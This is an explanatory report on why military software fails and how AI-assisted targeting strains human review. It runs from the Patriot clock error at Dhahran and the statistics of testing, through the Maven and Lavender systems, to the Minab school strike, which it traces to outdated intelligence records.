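Instructors can prepare crews only for known faults, and testers do not find every fault before a weapon goes to war. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired because a rounding error in its computer's clock, not a misjudgment by its crew, made the radar look for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

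### The clock error at Dhahran

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time to predict where it will be at the next scan. The system then processes only the echoes from a window, called the range gate, around that point. An object inside the window counts as a confirmed Scud.

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer, a 1970s design, kept 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* shows that this made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the clock was off by about 0.34 seconds.

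In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that this moved the window by 687 metres. That figure implies a Scud speed of 2,000 metres a second, but the report elsewhere gives 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Both figures far exceed the 137-metre shift, reached after about 20 hours, at which GAO estimated the system would lose its target.

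The rounding error should have been harmless, but an incomplete software improvement made it dangerous. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same tiny proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. But when engineers modified the old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the clock time and inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the full 0.34 seconds remained.

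Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal this fault. Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where the batteries would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and ran for days. After one hour of running, the window was off by only 7 metres, so a thousand trials in the first hour would all have gone well.

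The army did get a warning from Israeli crews, who recorded data from their Patriots. American commanders had declined to do so because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so after 20 hours it would reach 50%, the point at which Patriot loses a Scud. Nobody at the army's Patriot office did this calculation, and officials there assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long.

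They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. GAO reported that the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. It was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), so it may have spent its last two days in transit within the country.

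Army investigators thought the clock error was the most likely explanation but said that nobody would ever know for sure. Even if Patriot had tracked the Scud correctly, it might not have saved the barracks, since critics seriously doubted that it could hit Scuds at all.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Even testers who choose the right conditions can't easily rule out rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* at each use, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* only if it makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the largest *p* they would not reject, which is about 3/*n*. This is the rule used earlier for carrier landings. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than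 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

If a weapon completes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1%. A weapon with that failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, and would make about ten errors in 1,000 uses. To exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at one a day. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so they would then need about 1,700 more without another failure.

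Simulation can provide thousands of trials cheaply, but only under conditions that somebody programmed into it. The 3/*n* rule, however, assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. If one combat use in 100 takes place under conditions that no tester tried, and the system always fails under them, it will fail in at least 1% of combat uses even if it has passed a million tests. The Patriot at Dhahran was operating under such conditions after its twentieth hour of continuous use.

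A test can also be too easy because the crew knows what is coming. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* cites congressional auditors' findings on the navy's trials of Aegis, the system aboard *Vincennes*. The mock threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the area just before an event began, so crews could guess roughly when an attack would come, from where and of what type. The auditors did their interviews before *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so their criticism was not based on hindsight.

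### What machine learning adds

Once engineers understood the Patriot fault, they could point to the places in the program that caused it, and the auditors could check the correction by redoing the key calculations. A neural network, the kind of software behind most modern image recognition, has no such places, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts together. No single number represents a rule such as "treat this shape as a tank". Engineers who find an error can retrain the network with more examples, but they usually can't show that they have removed the cause.

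Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI testing with nuclear arms control. Inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, a test that experts on both sides could check. They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it occurs, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

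Testers must then rely on observed performance, which is a poor guide when conditions in the field differ from those in the test, a problem called distribution shift. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argues that battlefields will always vary more than the limited data used to build and check a system. This is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how common they are, and armed forces rarely publish how much accuracy their systems lose in the field. To illustrate the possible loss with invented figures, suppose a classifier identifies 98% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 70% in dust. If testers take 95% of their images in clear air, they will measure an accuracy of 96.6%. In a campaign where half of the images are dusty, the same software's accuracy falls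 to 84%, and its error rate rises from 3.4% to 16%.

More data from real combat would help, but there is little of it. Wars are infrequent, enemies change their equipment, and units may not record what their systems did, as happened with American Patriot missile units in 1991. Even a recording may not help much if nobody can reach the wreck to see what the target was.

Test statistics also depend on the assumption that difficult cases turn up by chance. A system that made one error in 10,000 tests may fail at every encounter once an enemy knows which pattern of paint or jamming signal causes the error. Testers can use a "red team", people who play the enemy and try to deceive the system, but the team may be less inventive than the real enemy.

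Finally, developers update these systems often, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Retraining a network on images of a new decoy can change how it classifies an old vehicle. Strictly, *n* in the 3/*n* rule then returns to zero. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a change affects how a weapon operates, but running 3,000 trials for each monthly release would be impractical for most programmes. Testers can repeat a fixed set of old cases after each update, which catches known errors that return but provides little evidence about new ones. The problem is older than machine learning. The army changed Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict.

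### Do the causes lie in how armed forces buy software?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces many of these failures to decisions that officials and contractors made long before anyone tested the finished product. Perrow and his critics disagreed about how organizations run dangerous systems. In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that both sides paid too little attention to an earlier stage, when the military acquires the software.

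The Pentagon has traditionally used a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, then a contractor designs and builds the software, then testers evaluate it, and finally the armed forces deploy it. Operators try the system only near the end, when changing its basic design would cost too much. Ding expects that contractors will therefore build confusing controls, fail to learn how crews will really use the system, and leave known problems in place because it is too late to fix them. Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could have changed its settings. The army fielded it because it had already spent the money.

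Ding's clearest case is the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned suddenly to port near Singapore on 21 August 2017 and hit an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. The ship's new steering system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. Its commander had not understood some of the automated functions during sea trials, so he had become used to running the system in backup mode. This mode removed some safeguards and let crew at several stations take over the steering. About an hour after he switched to backup mode, the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

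The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernized the system. Crews told investigators that they often disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The navy surveyed its crews only after the collision. They overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and the navy decided to add physical throttles. But the crew on the bridge were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, and either problem might have caused a collision even with better controls.

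For contrast, Ding uses the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. Planners assigned arrival and departure slots with software that Kessel Run, the air force's software unit, had developed in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. The software began to fail when the number of flights grew far beyond what it could handle. Liaison officers told the developers what the planners needed, and within 12 hours the developers had made several repairs. The programme that Kessel Run replaced had involved its users very little, even a decade after officials set its requirements.

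The four cases (the other two are *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003) can show that this mechanism exists, but not how much it matters. All three accidents involved waterfall development, but so did most American military software of the period, including much that never harmed anyone. If 90% of systems came from waterfall programmes and the method made no difference to safety, there would be a 73% chance that three accidents picked at random all involved it. Ding made his task somewhat harder by choosing accidents that others had used to illustrate the rival theories, but he chose them knowing how they had ended.

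The Kabul case is a single success, and it differs from the other cases in almost every respect. The software scheduled flights and did not control weapons, no enemy was trying to deceive it, and it did break down. Ding acknowledges that one mission does not prove a safety record over years, that all his cases are American, and that several causes overlap in each. He also doubts that continuous updating would suit nuclear command systems.

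His example of Dhahran only partly supports his theory. As it predicts, the developers did not know how long crews ran their Patriot batteries. But feedback from Israeli users reached the developers in time to act, and they had a correction ready in five days. Telling crews to restart the system every eight hours would probably have been enough, so the final failure was one of ordinary military communication. If Skeel is right, hurried wartime changes to the software had made the rounding error dangerous in the first place. Quick updates help when somebody checks each one thoroughly, but the pressure to be quick makes thorough checking harder.

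### Trials of autonomous boats and aircraft

Recent American drone programmes are closer to what Ding recommends, with early trials and frequent changes. The drone-boat tests, which a Pentagon spokesperson described as an "iterative approach, between operators and industry", have produced many accidents.

Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes two accidents involving unmanned boats. In July 2025 an unmanned boat stalled during a navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second unmanned boat from another manufacturer rammed it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Some weeks earlier, an unmanned craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, and rescuers pulled him out.

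A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined human error with software failures, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Each product could have passed its own tests because the communication fault lay in the connection between them. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation comes from one anonymous source.

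The air force's YFQ-42A, an unmanned jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after takeoff in California on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a statement by the manufacturer, General Atomics, attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Flights resumed after six weeks with corrected software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*.

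Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told Breaking Defense that the episode justified taking risks in testing instead of in operations. The crash supports his view, because it destroyed an aircraft but killed no one, and engineers found a fault that might otherwise have appeared in a squadron. But this is reassuring only about that fault. By 1 December 2026 the YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, one success excludes only failure rates above 95%.

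Some autonomous boats have done well. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) relays an announcement by the shipbuilder HII that two of its boats had completed sea trials, including trials in degraded conditions. Like most accident reports, the announcement doesn't give the number of runs or failures, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from either. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reports that the navy has sent a medium-sized unmanned vessel on its first deployment.

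Drones from the American company Anduril have failed both in trials and in war. In November 2025 two of its Altius drones crashed during air force tests. One of them fell 2.4 kilometres, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, crashed during army training in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction that it said it had fixed, but an army major told reporters that the aircraft still needed better "power management in extreme cold", DroneXL (2025) wrote. Rotor and battery problems are unrelated to AI and could also have occurred in a crewed helicopter.

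Combat in Ukraine exposed other weaknesses. Ukrainian forces received about 40 of the earlier Ghost drones in 2022, which proved vulnerable to Russian jamming, according to Mid Bay News. Officers of Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, the Ukrainian site dev.ua reported, citing an account of The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has said that Altius destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A weapon that often misses could still do that much damage, and neither side has published the number of launches. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former Anduril employees and Ukrainian drone operators, and found that some of the company's drones performed worse than its claims of battlefield readiness suggested.

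## What happens to human review when software proposes targets by the thousand?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests of an autonomous missile, but not of software that only proposes targets. The people who review its proposals therefore have to catch many of the errors, and they have far more to review than before. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts this at ten times what was possible before the system existed.

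### From sensor data to a proposed target

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its engineers trained computer-vision models to pick out vehicles and people. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which shows these models' output on one map with radar data, intercepted signals, documents and other intelligence. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.

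In a typical case, a vision model finds a possible target in a satellite image or drone feed and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the object as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The software also helps route the request through the chain of command for approval, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a Georgetown University study. In an early exercise in 2020, the software picked out an old tank in satellite pictures, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024).

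Some targets are first identified in images, but headquarters, depots and other fixed sites may come from intelligence databases compiled years earlier. A reviewer who sees such a site on the map has to check how old the record is, because the symbol doesn't show whether anyone has looked at the place recently.

Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Users can question the system in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded and ask for possible courses of action. The model can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use it to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, and after a strike it can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes.

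Air Force Times reports that the system also drafts a legal justification for each strike. This could save lawyers a lot of drafting time, but it could also weaken their review, because a lawyer who starts from a draft built on the same data as the proposal is not an independent check on that data.

Claude's future in Maven is doubtful. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for the department. The Pentagon has since reached agreements with other AI companies, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

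In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven platform would become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform. By September, all US combatant commands were using Maven and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

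### How much time each proposal gets

In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people for this, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Probasco reports this as a gain in efficiency, not as a comparison of how often the two cells chose a wrong target. If both handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller cell was responsible for about 100 times as many.

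Suppose ten teams review 1,000 proposals in 24 hours. If they work without a break, each team has 14.4 minutes per proposal. In that time it must confirm that the object matches its label, check the age of the intelligence, look for civilians and protected sites nearby, and consider whether the weapon suits the target. Giving each proposal an hour would take about 42 teams on duty around the clock.

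The army has much higher numbers in mind. It told congressional auditors that it had processed 55 targets a day with AI and could reach 5,000 with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. Probasco describes a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents that rate as something Maven can already do, but Probasco's wording is more cautious. For the same ten teams, these rates would mean:

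| Proposals in 24 hours | Time for each proposal |
|---|---|
| 55 | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 36 seconds |

These are averages, and a sensible team would spend less time on a radar station in the desert than on a building in a town. But the team has to know which cases are difficult, and a former barracks that now houses families may look easy if the database still lists it as a barracks.

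In *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, one officer describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The book, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, also reports that the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day with Maven's help. A clear picture of a tank column may need only a few seconds of review, so quick approval isn't proof of carelessness, but it does suggest that reviewers seldom go back to the underlying evidence.

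### More strikes at a lower error rate

Better software can reduce the share of strikes that hit the wrong target and still increase the number of wrong strikes. If a force carries out 100 strikes a day and 2% hit the wrong target, it makes two wrong strikes a day. If software halves the error rate to 1% but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, the force makes ten. The error rate would have to fall tenfold, to 0.2%, to keep the number of wrong strikes at two.

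This assumes that the extra strikes would not otherwise have happened. If a campaign has a fixed list of 10,000 targets, the slower force takes 100 days and makes 200 wrong strikes, while the faster one takes ten days and makes 100. Speed would then save lives, even without counting the people who might have died in another three months of war.

Whether the target list stays fixed is therefore very important. In Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets planners would have attacked anyway at a slower pace. But one limit that used to end bombing campaigns was running out of targets that staff had time to prepare, and software that produces a new list after each round of strikes removes that limit.

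Speed also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. If a headquarters takes three days to discover that one of its databases is out of date, the slower force will have carried out 300 strikes by then and the faster one 3,000. Scharre's point that the damage from a weapon depends on how much it can do before somebody stops it also applies to target lists.

### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known figures on how well Maven identifies objects come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in early 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy in bad weather or poor visibility below 30%.

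These percentages measure how well the software named objects before any person had checked the result, so they do not mean that 40% of Maven's targets were wrong. They also do not measure how often it marked something that was not there. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that in Ukraine, long after its deployment, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. If the area also contained 50 real vehicles and Maven found every one, analysts would still have to reject more than 95% of its detections.

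How people and software divide the work matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose analysts find 84% of the vehicles in a set of images, software finds 60%, and their errors are independent. If both search every image, together they miss 6.4% (0.16 × 0.40). If the analysts look only at what the software has flagged, the pair finds about 50% (0.84 × 0.60), which is worse than the analysts alone. The same would apply to a search for signs of civilians, where a miss can kill people. But analysts can't search every image. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

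Maven has probably improved a good deal since 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has developed its vision models, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has raised their accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that models can outperform humans working alone at detection and classification. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the agency, wants the armed forces to let software search images first by default. Neither source gives a percentage, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer one.

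Pierson also concedes that choosing targets is harder than general analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, whereas a targeting officer may need to know which model it is. The enemy also keeps changing its camouflage and equipment. There is little official guidance on what to do with the confidence score a model attaches to its answer, and these scores can be badly wrong. In 2021 an air force general said that an experimental targeting model had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. The developers had given it the wrong training data.

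All of this may be irrelevant when the target is a fixed building. If the coordinates come from a database, the strike on the school in Minab suggests that the important question is whether the record is still accurate.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel used two AI systems to help choose targets in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates people by their apparent links to militant groups. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

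According to those officers, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and the army had then allowed wide use of the list. If the same 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had little or no connection to a militant group. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

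The officers also said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If commanders expected those deaths, they were accepted collateral damage, not unintended outcomes in the sense used here. An attack on someone Lavender had wrongly marked was unintended, although an army that uses a list it knows to be 10% wrong can expect such errors.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ more about what the analysts did with the software than about the software itself. Even when a rule requires independent examination, an officer with dozens of names to clear can spend only 20 seconds on each.

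Later evidence has not settled the matter. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Human Rights Watch's September 2024 warning that Israel's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. A Just Security article still relies on press reports for the claim that operators often treated Lavender's output as if a person had made the decision. Airwars notes that Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in an AI-assisted strike. In the experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel, participants were less willing to approve strikes proposed by software, which seems to conflict with the officers' accounts. But an officer who doesn't trust the software may still approve a name in 20 seconds because of orders or a long queue.

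### What people got wrong without AI

A fair judgment of these systems has to consider the serious mistakes people can make without them. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a building the Taliban had seized. US Central Command's investigation found that the aircraft had taken off without a list of protected sites and that its targeting system had directed the crew to an open field. The crew then chose the nearest large building that roughly matched the description, which was the hospital.

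On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed the driver, an aid worker, for about eight hours. They expected a car bomb and interpreted ordinary errands and containers of water as preparations for an attack. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes both strikes to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes. Investigators suspected much the same mechanism aboard *Vincennes*.

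The Kabul strike also shows that a long review is not necessarily a good one. The review lasted eight hours, more than 30 times the 14.4 minutes in the earlier example, and the analysts still got it wrong because nobody seriously tested the first assumption.

A member of the Maven team argued that the ten Afghans would have lived if Google's withdrawal from the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The argument has some merit. The air force's inspector general said the footage showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss, and a model that drew a box around every person might have helped the analysts notice. But software that correctly labelled a car, a man and several containers would not have shown them what was in the containers. In the Kunduz case, a program without AI might well have prevented the attack by comparing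 the aim point with the list of protected sites.

The broader case for software is strong. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Kunduz and NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 as errors that large staffs and rigorous procedures failed to prevent. Software can process more information than people can and does not get tired. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led Central Command when it released its findings on the Kunduz attack in April 2016, favours using AI in target selection for a similar reason, Task & Purpose reported.

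Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Three per cent of an eight-hour shift is 14.4 minutes, so a team that receives all the evidence in one place and spends that long on it may do as much analysis as an analyst who once spent a whole shift on one target. But gathering the data was also partly a check. An analyst who telephones another office for a photograph may learn that it is four years old, and may never think to ask about its age when shown only the finished map.

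### Why nobody can compare the error rates

A fair comparison would need the share of strikes that were wrong, both with and without AI, for similar targets in similar conditions. No public data provide these figures, and the US military may not be able to produce them either.

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and the Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had meant. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments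 of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

The errors are also hard to count. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one shortly before the Iran war. With fewer investigators, the military will confirm fewer errors, and the recorded error rate may fall even if the real one rises. There is also no obvious group of strikes to use for comparison. Maven reportedly supported almost all the strikes in Iran, many of them on fixed military sites, while in Afghanistan American forces were often trying to tell fighters from other people in the same village. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan which found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians, so even perfect identification would not have prevented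 the other half.

If the military logged which tools it used for each strike, the comparison would be possible but laborious. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, investigators would need a reliable verdict on about 2,300 strikes of each kind. The Iran war alone would provide more than enough AI-assisted strikes. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no error rates to support this, and neither do critics who say that AI has made targeting less accurate.

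### When approval is not control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

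Their warning is compatible with what the Pentagon says. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An article in Global Security Review describes how analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides. All of this can be true of a mistaken strike even if nobody had a realistic chance of noticing the error. Approval gives reviewers control only if they have time to investigate, evidence that did not come from the proposal, and freedom to say no. The Pentagon does not appear to publish how often reviewers reject proposals or how long they take to do so, which would reveal a lot about whether they have that control.

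In July, members of both parties proposed a partial remedy, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). It would require human approval for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapon systems and, for five years, a second source to verify each target. *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) describes the second source as a non-AI source. This would help if a vision model mistook a bus for a missile launcher, but it would do little against an outdated record that people had compiled by hand, because that record would itself count as a non-AI source.

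The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee reviewers "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", but does not specify how much time that would take. In November the legal scholars Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting, in *Questions for Congress*.

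## How did a school in Minab come to be struck as a military target in 2026?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. US intelligence still listed the building as military about ten years after it had become a school. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven software, and many people immediately blamed AI for the strike on the school. The published evidence points mainly to bad records and skipped checks, although the software may have given people a reason to skip the checks.

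### The strike and its death toll

The school was closing when the missiles hit. Staff had heard that war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children, according to accounts collected by Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class, said that the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that the head teacher had time to move pupils into a prayer room and call their parents before the second missile hit that area.

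Airwars counts at least two missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, counts three and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit. If Zakeri's timing is right, nobody could have reassessed it before the second.

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. But on 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. State media may have mistaken the earlier official total for the number of children. The true toll is probably close to 157, because the prosecutor and Airwars nearly agree and Airwars confirmed most of the prosecutor's names from independent sources.

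Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to use. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons, not stray ones, hit the school. The school was on a US target list, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March. The missiles therefore seem to have hit their intended target, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

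### How a school stayed on the target list

PolitiFact reported that satellite images show the building as part of the naval base in 2013 and partitioned off by 2016. In those years, according to Just Security, the watchtowers came down, a fence went up and three public entrances opened. The new school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. It had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

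The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, nevertheless kept labelling the building as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives the most detailed explanation. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the official record.

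That record was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The DIA plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the replacement is years behind schedule. Congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Some US target data for Syria were also outdated in the mid-2010s, by which time they were 10 or 20 years old.

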